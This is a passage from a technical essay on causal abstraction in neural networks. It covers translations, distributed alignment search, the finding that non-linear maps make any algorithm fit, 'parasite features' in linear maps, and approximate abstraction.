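Choosing a different τ doesn't help. The coarse model has four variables and the fine-grained model has five, so at most one of the four separate groups could contain two fine-grained variables. For at least one caller, the sent message and the arriving message would then each depend on a single fine-grained variable. Those two variables would have to determine each other, but no two of the five do.

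The counterexample as first proposed added independent random noise to each line. That version fails because changing the switchboard would change which noise affected which message. The probabilities would stay the same, but a τ-abstraction has to match in every context. Without the noise, the example satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definitions, so the conjecture is false unless one of the unspecified technical conditions excludes it. Such a condition might be hard to justify, because coarse variables often depend on different fine-grained variables at different times. For example, the amount of air in a room depends on whichever molecules are there at the time.

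Lorenz and Tull also discuss the conjecture. In their framework, restricting strong abstractions to fine-grained interventions that set variables to fixed values is equivalent to finding separate groups of variables. They add that this equivalence does not settle the conjecture, because their definitions differ from Beckers and Halpern's.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, claim to have other examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, in which concepts correspond to directions in a space of fine-grained values and not to separate variables. Suppose the fine-grained variables are a and b, and the concepts are their sum and their difference. To set the sum to 10 without changing the difference, we would have to shift a and b equally, by an amount that depends on their current values. But the only available interventions are to fix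 a, fix b or fix both. Fixing one of them doesn't determine the sum, and fixing both also determines the difference. No fine-grained intervention therefore corresponds to setting the sum alone, so the abstraction is not strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense. If we first re-describe the fine-grained model with a + b and a − b as its variables, each concept has its own variable and can be set separately.

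## Re-describing the finer model before grouping its variables

The sum and the difference of two variables, a and b, can't have separate groups of variables, because the sum and the difference both depend on a and b. But when neither variable affects the other, adding the same amount to each changes only the sum. For example, if a = 5 and b = 1, adding 2 to each raises the sum from 6 to 10 and leaves the difference at 4. The definitions so far don't count this as an intervention, because the new values depend on the old ones.

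Researchers who study neural networks often face this problem. A network's neurons are variables, each computed from a weighted sum of others. According to *Causal Abstraction*, a concept is typically spread over many neurons that also carry other concepts. A test that requires each concept to have its own group of neurons can therefore reject a concept that the network uses.

### Operations that use the old equations

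An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. *Causal Abstraction* generalizes this to an interventional, which is any operation that takes a model's equations and returns new ones, which can depend on the old ones. For example, to set a + b to 10 without changing a − b, we compute d = a − b from the old equations, then set a = (10 + d)/2 and b = (10 − d)/2.

Without further limits this notion is far too broad, since it includes swapping all the equations for unrelated ones. *Causal Abstraction* therefore singles out sets of interventionals that combine in the same way as ordinary interventions. Such a set is an intervention algebra, and its basic operations obey two laws:

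- Operations on different targets give the same result in either order.
- When two operations have the same target, the later one overrides the earlier one.

Suppose a variable's equation gives it the value 472, and the operations fix single digits. Fixing the tens digit at 9 and the units digit at 1, in either order, gives 491. Fixing the tens digit at 9 and then at 3 gives 432, as if the first operation had never happened. We can therefore treat each digit as a variable that we can set, although the model contains only the whole number. But switching a yes-or-no variable to its opposite breaks the second law, because doing it twice restores the original value when it should have the same effect as doing it once.

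Our operations on the sum and the difference obey both laws. Setting the sum to 10 and the difference to 2, in either order, gives a = 6 and b = 4.

### Translation by a reversible map

We can also start from the new variables and derive the operations. A translation is a reversible map τ that re-describes every state of a model in new variables. If F stands for all the old equations together, the new equations are

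F_new = τ∘F∘τ⁻¹.

We turn the new description back into the old one, apply the old equations, and translate the result. To set a variable in the new description, we apply the old equations, translate the result, overwrite that variable, and translate back. *Causal Abstraction* proves that these operations always form an intervention algebra, and that a translation is always an exact transformation. Because the translation τ is reversible, the new description keeps every distinction between states.

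Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, combine translation with constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable has its own group of fine-grained variables. Given a class C of permitted translations, such as all linear ones, a coarse model is an abstraction-under-translation of a fine-grained model if some translation in C turns the fine-grained model into one that the coarse model constructively abstracts. They propose this as a definition of what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm.

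Kinetic and potential energy both depend on an object's mass, and translation solves the problem this causes. We can re-describe mass, speed and height as mass, kinetic energy and potential energy. This is reversible if mass is positive and speed is never negative, because we can then work out the speed and height from the new variables. Each energy now has its own variable, and the coarse model can ignore the mass. Setting the kinetic energy now means leaving the mass alone and choosing the speed that gives that energy, as a physicist would.

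Translation can't separate every pair of concepts. Consider the two rooms that each have their own lamp and share a corridor lamp. The three lamps have eight states. Both rooms are lit in five, only the first room in one, only the second in one, and neither in one. If each room's concept had its own group of new variables, these counts would factor, so the count for "both" times the count for "neither" would equal the count for "only the first" times the count for "only the second". But 5 × 1 is not 1 × 1, so no reversible re-description gives the two concepts separate groups.

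That argument assumes that every state has a coarse value. *Causal Abstraction* allows maps that leave some states without one, but Beckers and Halpern do not. If we assign no coarse value to the four states where the corridor lamp is on, each room depends only on its own lamp.

### Comparing two comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a task that psychologists designed to test abstract thought. A person sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match. They match if the objects within each pair are the same, or if the objects within each pair are different. A square and a circle match a smile and a frown, because the objects differ within each pair. Two squares do not match a smile and a frown.

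The obvious algorithm is a small circuit. Its inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1, and the other variables are

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise,
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise,
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The paper also gives a neural network, with weights chosen by hand, that implements the circuit. It uses the function ReLU(n), which is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer compares the objects in each pair:

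H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Write p for H₁ + H₂ and q for H₃ + H₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. The second layer and the output are

K₁ = ReLU(p − q), K₂ = ReLU(q − p), K₃ = p, K₄ = q,
Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄).

The network's answer is "alike" when Y is 0 and "not alike" when Y is positive. Three inputs show how it works.

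| Input | First layer | Second layer | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike (both match) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike (both differ) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |

The last two weights have to be negative, although one version of the paper gives them as +0.99. With plus signs, the input 1, 0, 0, 1 would make Y 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "not alike". The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs in both places. The weights also have to be slightly smaller than 1 in size, since with −1 the last row of the table would give 0 instead of 0.01.

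We can group this network's variables without re-describing them first. B₁ corresponds to the group {H₁, H₂} and has the value 1 when those two neurons are equal. B₂ corresponds to {H₃, H₄} in the same way, and the coarse model ignores the second layer. To test an intervention, we run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1 but set H₁ and H₂ to 1 and 0, the values they have when the first pair of inputs differ. Y becomes 0.01, so the answer changes to "not alike". In the circuit, setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ is 1 also makes C equal 0.

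The match holds only for values that some input produces. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both 1. If we force both to 1, they are equal, so B₁ should be 1. If the second pair matches, the circuit then outputs "alike", but Y is 0.02 and the network outputs "not alike". The map for B₁ must therefore assign no coarse value to this setting.

### A circuit that skips a step

Geiger and colleagues then describe a second circuit, M*, with the same inputs and different variables in the middle:

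D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise,
D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, computed directly from all four inputs,
C = D₂.

M* gives the same outputs as the original circuit, but none of its variables represents whether the second pair match. We can recover that concept because the second pair match exactly when D₁ = D₂. Let B₁ = D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This map is reversible and translates M* into the original circuit. If C contains the map, M* implements the circuit and has a counterpart for each of the circuit's concepts.

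The counterpart of a simple intervention is complicated, though. Suppose both pairs match, so that every variable in the middle of either circuit is 1. In the original circuit, setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer to "not alike". In M*, setting D₁ to 0 has no effect on the answer, because no other variable depends on D₁. To get the effect of setting B₁ to 0, we have to replace two equations:

D₁ = 0,
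D₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ, and 0 otherwise.

Even this works only if nobody has intervened on B₂. If someone has, D₂ must become a constant instead, so the right replacement depends on the equations already in place.

Some people would therefore deny that M* contains the original circuit's concepts. In the original circuit, C uses the result of each comparison. In M*, D₁ affects nothing. Nothing in M* computes whether the second pair match until we write that comparison into the equation for D₂, so on this view we added that concept ourselves.

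Geiger and colleagues accept that M* implements the circuit in a minimal sense. The operations give complete control over M*, and we can use them to answer correctly every question of the form "what would happen if B₁ were 0?". Geiger and colleagues think the intuition that M* does not implement the circuit arises because we usually want explanations to predict new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making two comparisons and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to solve the task with arrows, because she can replace an old comparison with the new one. We would have no reason to expect this of a child who worked as M* does, since M* has no separate result for the second pair that a new comparison could replace.

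### Which re-descriptions to permit

Only a limit on the translations could exclude M*. A stricter rule for grouping variables would not, because the translation of M* is exactly the original circuit, leaving nothing to group.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), who work in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, call a reversible re-description followed by a constructive abstraction "iso-constructive". They require the re-description to keep the model's inputs separate from its other variables, and the re-described model to have no causal loops. For example, if b is a copy of a and we re-describe the two as their sum and difference, the equation for each new variable refers to both new variables, which makes a loop. Lorenz and Tull would reject this re-description, whereas *Causal Abstraction* permits models with loops.

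They also prove that every iso-constructive abstraction is strong. Every coarse intervention has a fine-grained counterpart if we count operations such as "change the sum and keep the difference" as interventions. This changes what counts as an abstraction, because the sum and the difference failed to be strong under Beckers and Halpern's definition, which only allows interventions that set variables to fixed values.

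M* satisfies both of Lorenz and Tull's conditions, since its translation leaves the inputs unchanged and creates no loops. Their stricter "mechanism-level" definition compares individual equations, and they say that Englberger and Dhami's definition is equivalent after a correction. M* also meets the stricter definition if we translate first, because every equation then matches exactly. To exclude M*, we would have to limit the translations further, for example to rotations.

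### Finding a rotation

A rotation turns the axes we use to describe a set of numbers and leaves the distances between points unchanged. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a small network why this can be enough. The network computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Rounded to two decimal places, its neurons are

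H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,
H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and its answer is "yes" when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm has one variable that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂, and its answer is "yes" when both copies are 1.

We can test the match with an interchange intervention, which takes a variable's value on one input, the source, and puts it into a run on another input, the base. Let the base be 0, 1 and the source 1, 1. In the algorithm, swapping in the copy of x₁ makes both copies 1, so the answer is "yes". In the network, swapping in H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and swapping in H₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. The answer is "no" in both cases, so neither neuron corresponds to the copy of x₁.

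The network's weights amount to a rotation by 20 degrees, so we can undo it by rotating the neurons' values back by 20 degrees. The new coordinates are

0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = x₁,
−0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = x₂.

If we swap in the first coordinate from the source and then convert back to the original neurons, H₁ is 0.60 and H₂ is 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes", as it should.

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance for a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns one:

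1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the layer's values in both runs.
3. Replace the coordinates for one variable in the base run with those from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, whose answer we can always work out.
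5. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the rotation to reduce an error. Earlier methods had to try groupings of neurons one at a time.

The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is how often the network and the algorithm agree without a swap. The small network above scores 100 per cent on that simpler test, although swaps of single neurons show that it doesn't match the algorithm neuron by neuron. When a task has two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50 per cent, so a score of 60 per cent is weak evidence. The search could also find a rotation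 that works only on the training swaps, so *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures the score on swaps held back from training.

Even a perfect score covers only the final answers, and only for values that come from real inputs. Lorenz and Tull therefore define a separate kind of abstraction for swaps. They point out that the work that introduced these rotated swaps did not define the abstraction the swaps were supposed to test.

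### Results on trained networks

In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network to compare two pairs until it made no mistakes, then looked for the circuit with variables B₁ and B₂. Two years later, Geiger and colleagues reported that the search had found no direct grouping of neurons that matched the circuit. With a learned rotation, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent. The failure to find a grouping therefore did not mean that the network lacked the two comparisons.

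The 2023 paper also checked whether each comparison was just a record of the two objects in a pair. Such a record would pass the same test, because swapping in both objects from another input also swaps in whether they match. But the researchers could not split the network's coordinates for "the first pair match" into separate coordinates for the two objects, so they concluded that the network had computed the relation itself.

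They got a different result for a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word, such as "dog" in the first and "mammal" in the second. The proposed algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. A learned rotation again scored 100 per cent, but this time the coordinates broke down into one part for each word. The coordinates that seemed to represent "implies" were a record of the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. So a perfect score doesn't show that a network has already computed a concept at the layer where we find it.

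The search also depends on how many coordinates we assign to each variable. At first, researchers had to find this number by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version of the search that learns the number along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

A rotation is not enough for some networks. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes which symbol it is and whose magnitude encodes its place in the sequence. Two copies of the same symbol lie along the same line, so no rotation gives each place its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, though they also note that a growing body of research, largely on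 language models, assumes such variables can be found with linear maps.

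## When unrestricted maps make every abstraction succeed

Some networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate, which is a reason to permit more kinds of translation. But if we permit every reversible translation, the test for causal abstraction becomes almost as uninformative as the basic test is when applied to a very detailed model. Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

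### Rocks, walls and clocks

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object, even a rock, runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock keeps changing slightly, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. John Searle argued in 1992 that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the word processor WordStar.

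Geiger and colleagues point out that these arguments treat each state of the program as a single undivided thing and place very few constraints on the map. The map for the rock covers only the four states that occurred. David Chalmers replied to these arguments that a proper map should also cover what the rock would have done if it had started differently.

Chalmers showed in 1996 that even this is not enough. Suppose an object has a clock, which moves reliably from one state to the next, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial position stands for one starting state of the program. From the dial position and the time, we can work out which state the program would have reached and label that combination with it. The labels are then correct for every starting state, although the object does nothing except keep time.

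Chalmers therefore also required the program's state to have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the causal links among the object's parts must match the links in the program. The clock and dial fail this test because every memory cell would depend on the same clock and the same dial.

Constructive abstraction similarly requires that each coarse variable have its own group of fine-grained variables and that the two models match under intervention. Abstraction-under-translation imposes these requirements only after we have re-described the system. If any re-description is allowed, we can choose the parts to suit the program.

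### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test trivial for neural networks. Any algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different internal values at every layer.
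3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the neurons makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The translation uses a separate reversible map for each layer and leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged. The result covers interchange interventions, the kind that researchers normally test.

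The fifth condition requires the algorithm and the network to agree on the final answers, so a network that adds numbers doesn't count as multiplying them. But the theorem makes every claim about the steps between input and answer trivial, much as Newman's objection reduced Russell's claims about unobserved objects to a claim about how many there are.

The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost always meet the second condition before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that this rarely happens.

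### How the proof works

The task of deciding whether two pairs are alike illustrates the idea. Each input has four digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs, which we label 0 to 15 by reading the digits as a binary number. The algorithm is the circuit that computes B₁ (whether the digits in the first pair match) and B₂ (whether those in the second pair match), then compares the results.

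In a layer with three neurons, the second condition ensures that each input n produces a different setting of the neurons, so we can re-describe that setting as (n, n, n). Each of the three new variables identifies the input, so we can look up the value of B₁ from the first and the value of B₂ from the second, and the third is spare.

Now let the base input be 0, 0, 1, 1, which is number 3, and the source 1, 0, 0, 0, which is number 8. Swapping in the source's value for B₁ gives (8, 3, 3). No input produces this triple, so we are free to choose which setting of the neurons it stands for. In the circuit, the swap sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, so the answer should be "not alike". By the third condition, some settings of the neurons make the network output "not alike". We choose one that no input produces and let (8, 3, 3) stand for it.

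We then do the same for every other triple that a swap can create. The proof shows there are always enough unused settings and extends the method to many layers and infinitely many inputs.

After this, every swap gives the right answer, but only because we worked out the answers ourselves and built them into the map. The network contributes a setting for each answer, just as Chalmers's object contributes a clock and a dial.

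The proof assumes that a neuron's value can have unlimited digits. A real computer stores only finitely many, so one neuron can't hold a different code for each of infinitely many texts. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore also ran experiments.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

They first trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs until it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They then used three kinds of map to look for the circuit: one that left the neurons as they were, a rotation, and a reversible neural network with ten layers.

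Leaving the neurons unchanged generally gave the worst results. With rotations, interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent loss of separation disappeared.

They also tried an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still scored more than 80 per cent in the first layer. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

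The exception was an algorithm that copies the first of the four objects and then computes the answer in a single step. All three kinds of map scored only about 50 per cent on it. Further tests suggested that the network still encoded the first object but that the non-linear map was too small to use it. Maps that researchers can train are therefore weaker than those in the theorem.

The second set of experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a melon to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

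Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet with a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm to models of every size, including the two that never learned it. The match was perfect for all sizes before training but less good for the two smallest models afterward, perhaps because late training made the information in their internal values harder to reach.

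These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model solves the task. The proof suggests why a model can fail the task and still score well. The model's own answers matter only when a swap leaves its internal values unchanged. After any other swap, the map can set those values to whichever ones produce the answer that the algorithm requires.

### Several algorithms for one network

A successful match between an algorithm and a network doesn't rule out other algorithms. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it.

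Some of this is harmless. In the experiment on pairs, the non-linear map also aligned the network with an algorithm that compares the first pair and then does everything else in one step. This algorithm is the circuit with B₂ left out, so both can correctly describe the same network at different levels of detail.

In other cases, the conflict is real. A reversible map turns the circuit M*, described earlier, into the ordinary circuit, and its inverse does the reverse. If we permit both maps, any network that implements one circuit also implements the other, although only the ordinary circuit has a separate result for the second pair.

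Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network really uses therefore has to restrict the maps or add a further test.

### Permitting only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to permit only rotations or other linear maps. One argument for this is that a later part of a system can easily use information it can extract with a weighted sum. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they compare brain recordings with computer models, although Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers consider linear maps too permissive and others too strict.

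The theorem does not apply to linear maps, because a linear map can't assign an arbitrary meaning to each combination of values. The language-model experiments suggest that this restriction affects the results. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly before, during and after this learning. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance on the task, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

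Sutter and colleagues say that this result inclines them to think networks encode concepts linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

Permitting only linear maps also introduces circularity, because researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how networks encode concepts, and the restriction assumes part of the answer. They will miss concepts in networks like the one that stores a symbol's place in the length of a vector.

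### Parasite features

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". We can add numbers to this example. Let n be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and let the model write "are" when n is above 0. Now add a neuron g that is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". No other part of the model takes g as input, so the model behaves exactly as before.

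Consider the false rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Nothing in the model follows this rule. But suppose we re-describe g and n as

u = g,
v = n − g.

This linear map is reversible, since we can recover g = u and n = u + v. "The man" becomes u = −1, v = 0, and "the woman" becomes u = 1, v = −2. We can then swap u between sentences.

| Base | Source | u and v after the swap | n | Verb |
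|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | The woman | 1, 0 | 1 | are |
| The woman | The man | −1, −2 | −3 | is |
| The woman | Another woman | 1, −2 | −1 | is |

Whenever the swap changes the gender, the verb follows the false rule. A researcher who saw only the first two rows might conclude that gender controls the verb through u. In fact, g distinguishes the sentences, n controls the verb, and only the map connects g and n. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

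A linear map can provably create such a link whenever a layer has one direction along which the inputs form two separate, tight clusters and another along which movement changes the output. The clusters must be tight because the map has to stretch the difference between them enough to change the output without stretching the differences within each cluster that far.

The proof also requires the model's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, a condition the theorem leaves out. The third row of the table shows why. When the base and the source have the same value of u, the swap changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the false rule requires "are".

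Rotations can create parasites too, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't stretch the coordinates. If we rotate g and n by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that combines them equally, "the man" ends up with n = 0, which is too low to produce "are". If the values of g were −3 and 3 instead, n would be 2 and the swap would produce "are".

### Gender, carrying and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasites in real language models. Each map rotates a whole layer and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates.

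They first tested the false rule about gender on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. All the subjects were singular, so the model's ordinary answers didn't match the rule. They therefore measured how far each swap shifted the relative probability of singular and plural verbs. The more flexible maps had strong effects on sentences not used in training, and stronger effects than rotations.

They repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation made the verb form required by the rule about 8 times more probable relative to the other form, and the best flexible map made it about 17 times more probable. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached roughly 12 times, possibly because rotations alone were finding parasites.

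The study also tested a more plausible variable, since no researcher would seriously propose that rule about gender. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. A 2025 benchmark for methods of interpreting networks had proposed that a model might do this with a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 38 + 45 with "no carry" from 12 + 34 should change the answer from 83 to 73. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible maps appeared to find it.

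Three checks suggest that what they found was a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues moved the model's internal state to many different points in the two chosen coordinates. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. When they did the same for real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced their verbs.
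- They removed the two coordinates from the model, and its accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. Removing two coordinates at random left it at about 99.1 per cent, so the model barely needed the ones that the map had found.
- They trained maps to use the same difference between sums to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Every amount worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. A carry should change the answer by 10 and by nothing else.

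The last check is the most convincing because it shows that the method would have "found" a variable for almost any rule about how carrying affects the answer. Removing coordinates provides weaker evidence, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Llama may still have a variable for carrying that linear maps can't isolate. The definition of a parasite is also inexact, because Sutter and colleagues require the two directions to be "causally independent" but offer only conditions that they think are usually sufficient for independence. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but carrying affects the tens digit, so in the carrying example the claim that the map joined two unrelated directions has to rest on the checks.

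It is also unclear how often parasites mislead researchers in practice. Carrying is the paper's only example of a parasite that resembles a variable someone had seriously proposed.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

We could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. The training results give this idea some support. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. We may therefore be able to infer something about what the model has learned from the simplest map that works, though not from the existence of some map.

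But we still need to know how much accuracy would justify a more complex map. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled answer for causal abstraction either.

A comparison can partly replace the missing rule. We can fit the same kind of map to the trained network and to an untrained copy, and see how much better it does on the trained one. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on both, so its success is no evidence about what the trained model learned. The test of changing sums by 1 to 9 is similar, but it compares the proposed algorithm with absurd ones on the same network. Comparisons like these can show that a map is too powerful for its score to mean much, but a map that passes them still may not have found the variables that the network uses.

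### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof is a look-up table, so it should fail on inputs that weren't used to build it. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The maps in the main experiments, however, had worked well on new sentences. A map fitted to particular names is weak evidence of how the model identifies the person who receives the gift.

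We could therefore require a map to work on new inputs that differ substantially from the training examples. This is a good way to detect memorisation, but it doesn't exclude parasites. In a third experiment with Llama, Sutter and colleagues used descriptions such as "The movie was excellent and wonderful" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to link entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative sentiment, whatever the adjectives, then tested it on nouns and adjectives it had not been trained on. Swapping between the two kinds of noun still increased the probability of the sentiment required by the false link, relative to the other sentiment, by a factor of about 37.

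This is not surprising, because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that affects the sentiment it outputs. Since both directions work for new words, the false link between them also works for new words.

A stronger test would change the process as well as the words. If a variable really represents carrying, we might expect the model to use it when adding three numbers, or numbers with more digits. The same reasoning underlies the earlier example of a child who learns to compare arrows.

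### Accepting a weak notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues think the choice of C, the class of permitted translations, should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. We could then accept that a network implements many algorithms in a minimal sense and ask separately which of them explain its behaviour.

This avoids having to find a single correct restriction on maps, but it makes "implements" a very weak word. If C contains every reversible map and the theorem's conditions hold, "the network implements the algorithm" means only that the two give the same answers. Any stronger claim about the network then depends almost entirely on the further demand for an explanation.

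Philosophical accounts of representation suggest what some of that work could be. Geiger and colleagues list three requirements for a part of a system to represent a property in a task: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In the example of the man and the woman, the second requirement excludes the parasite, because the neuron g carries information about gender but the model never uses it to choose a verb.

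To apply this requirement, however, we need evidence about what the network does when nobody intervenes. A successful swap is not enough, because the map used for the swap may have created the link. We can get some of this evidence by removing the relevant coordinates and checking whether the network still performs the task.

The requirement about misrepresentation raises a different difficulty. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it labels as the same. A circuit with this error built in matches the network perfectly and the correct circuit does not, so on Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly implements only the circuit with the error. Yet it seems natural to say that the network is comparing the objects and gets one case wrong. To say this, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits the network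 less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because a larger system corrects the network's answer.

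## Approximate and lossy causal abstraction

A network that compares objects correctly except for one pair closely but not exactly matches the circuit for the task. Many coarse models in science are also approximate. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for understanding and controlling them. Chalupka and colleagues grouped detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific into a few coarse states, and one of the temperature states corresponded to the climate pattern El Niño. Their coarse model predicted the effects of the wind only approximately. To judge such models, we need to measure how far they are from an exact abstraction.

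### Measuring the gap

In an exact abstraction, intervening on the detailed model and then coarse-graining the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures how far apart the two outcomes are when they differ.

The measure starts with a distance d on coarse states, such as the difference between two temperatures in degrees. For a fine-grained intervention i in a context u (one setting of the influences from outside the model),

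gap(u, i) = d(τ(M_fine(u, i)), M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i))).

The map τ_U translates contexts, and ω translates interventions. The coarse model's error is its largest gap over all contexts and allowed interventions, with τ_U chosen to minimize that gap. If the error is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction. With α = 0, this is the τ-abstraction of Beckers and Halpern.

The definition lets the user choose both the distance and the tolerable α. A one-degree error that is harmless in an office may be too large in an incubator. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* suggests that a researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender could give errors about gender a weight of zero. But this violates the paper's requirement that different states be a positive distance apart. With such weights, an error of zero shows only that the abstraction is exact about the features with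 nonzero weight.

### Worst case or average

An office has a radiator that brings the room to 20 degrees and a fan heater that brings it to 22. A coarse model records only whether the heating is on, so it has to predict the same temperature for both heaters.

| Predicted temperature | Largest gap | Average gap if people use the radiator 90% of the time | Average gap if they use it 10% of the time |
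|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A prediction of 21 has the smallest worst-case gap. The smallest average gap comes from predicting the temperature of whichever heater people use more. A prediction of 20 therefore has a small average gap while most people use the radiator and a large one once habits change, although neither heater has changed. A prediction of 21 is one degree away from both outcomes, so its average gap is the same however often each heater is used.

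*Approximate Causal Abstraction* also defines an average version. For each coarse intervention, this version averages the gap over contexts and over the fine-grained ways of carrying out the intervention, weighting each way by how often people use it. It then takes the largest of these averages.

The argument for averaging is that the worst case can be absurd. We could set a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average molecular energy matches that temperature. Nobody who turns up a thermostat means this, and a heater with a fan makes a fairly even temperature far more likely, so a probability-weighted average gives the uneven case almost no weight.

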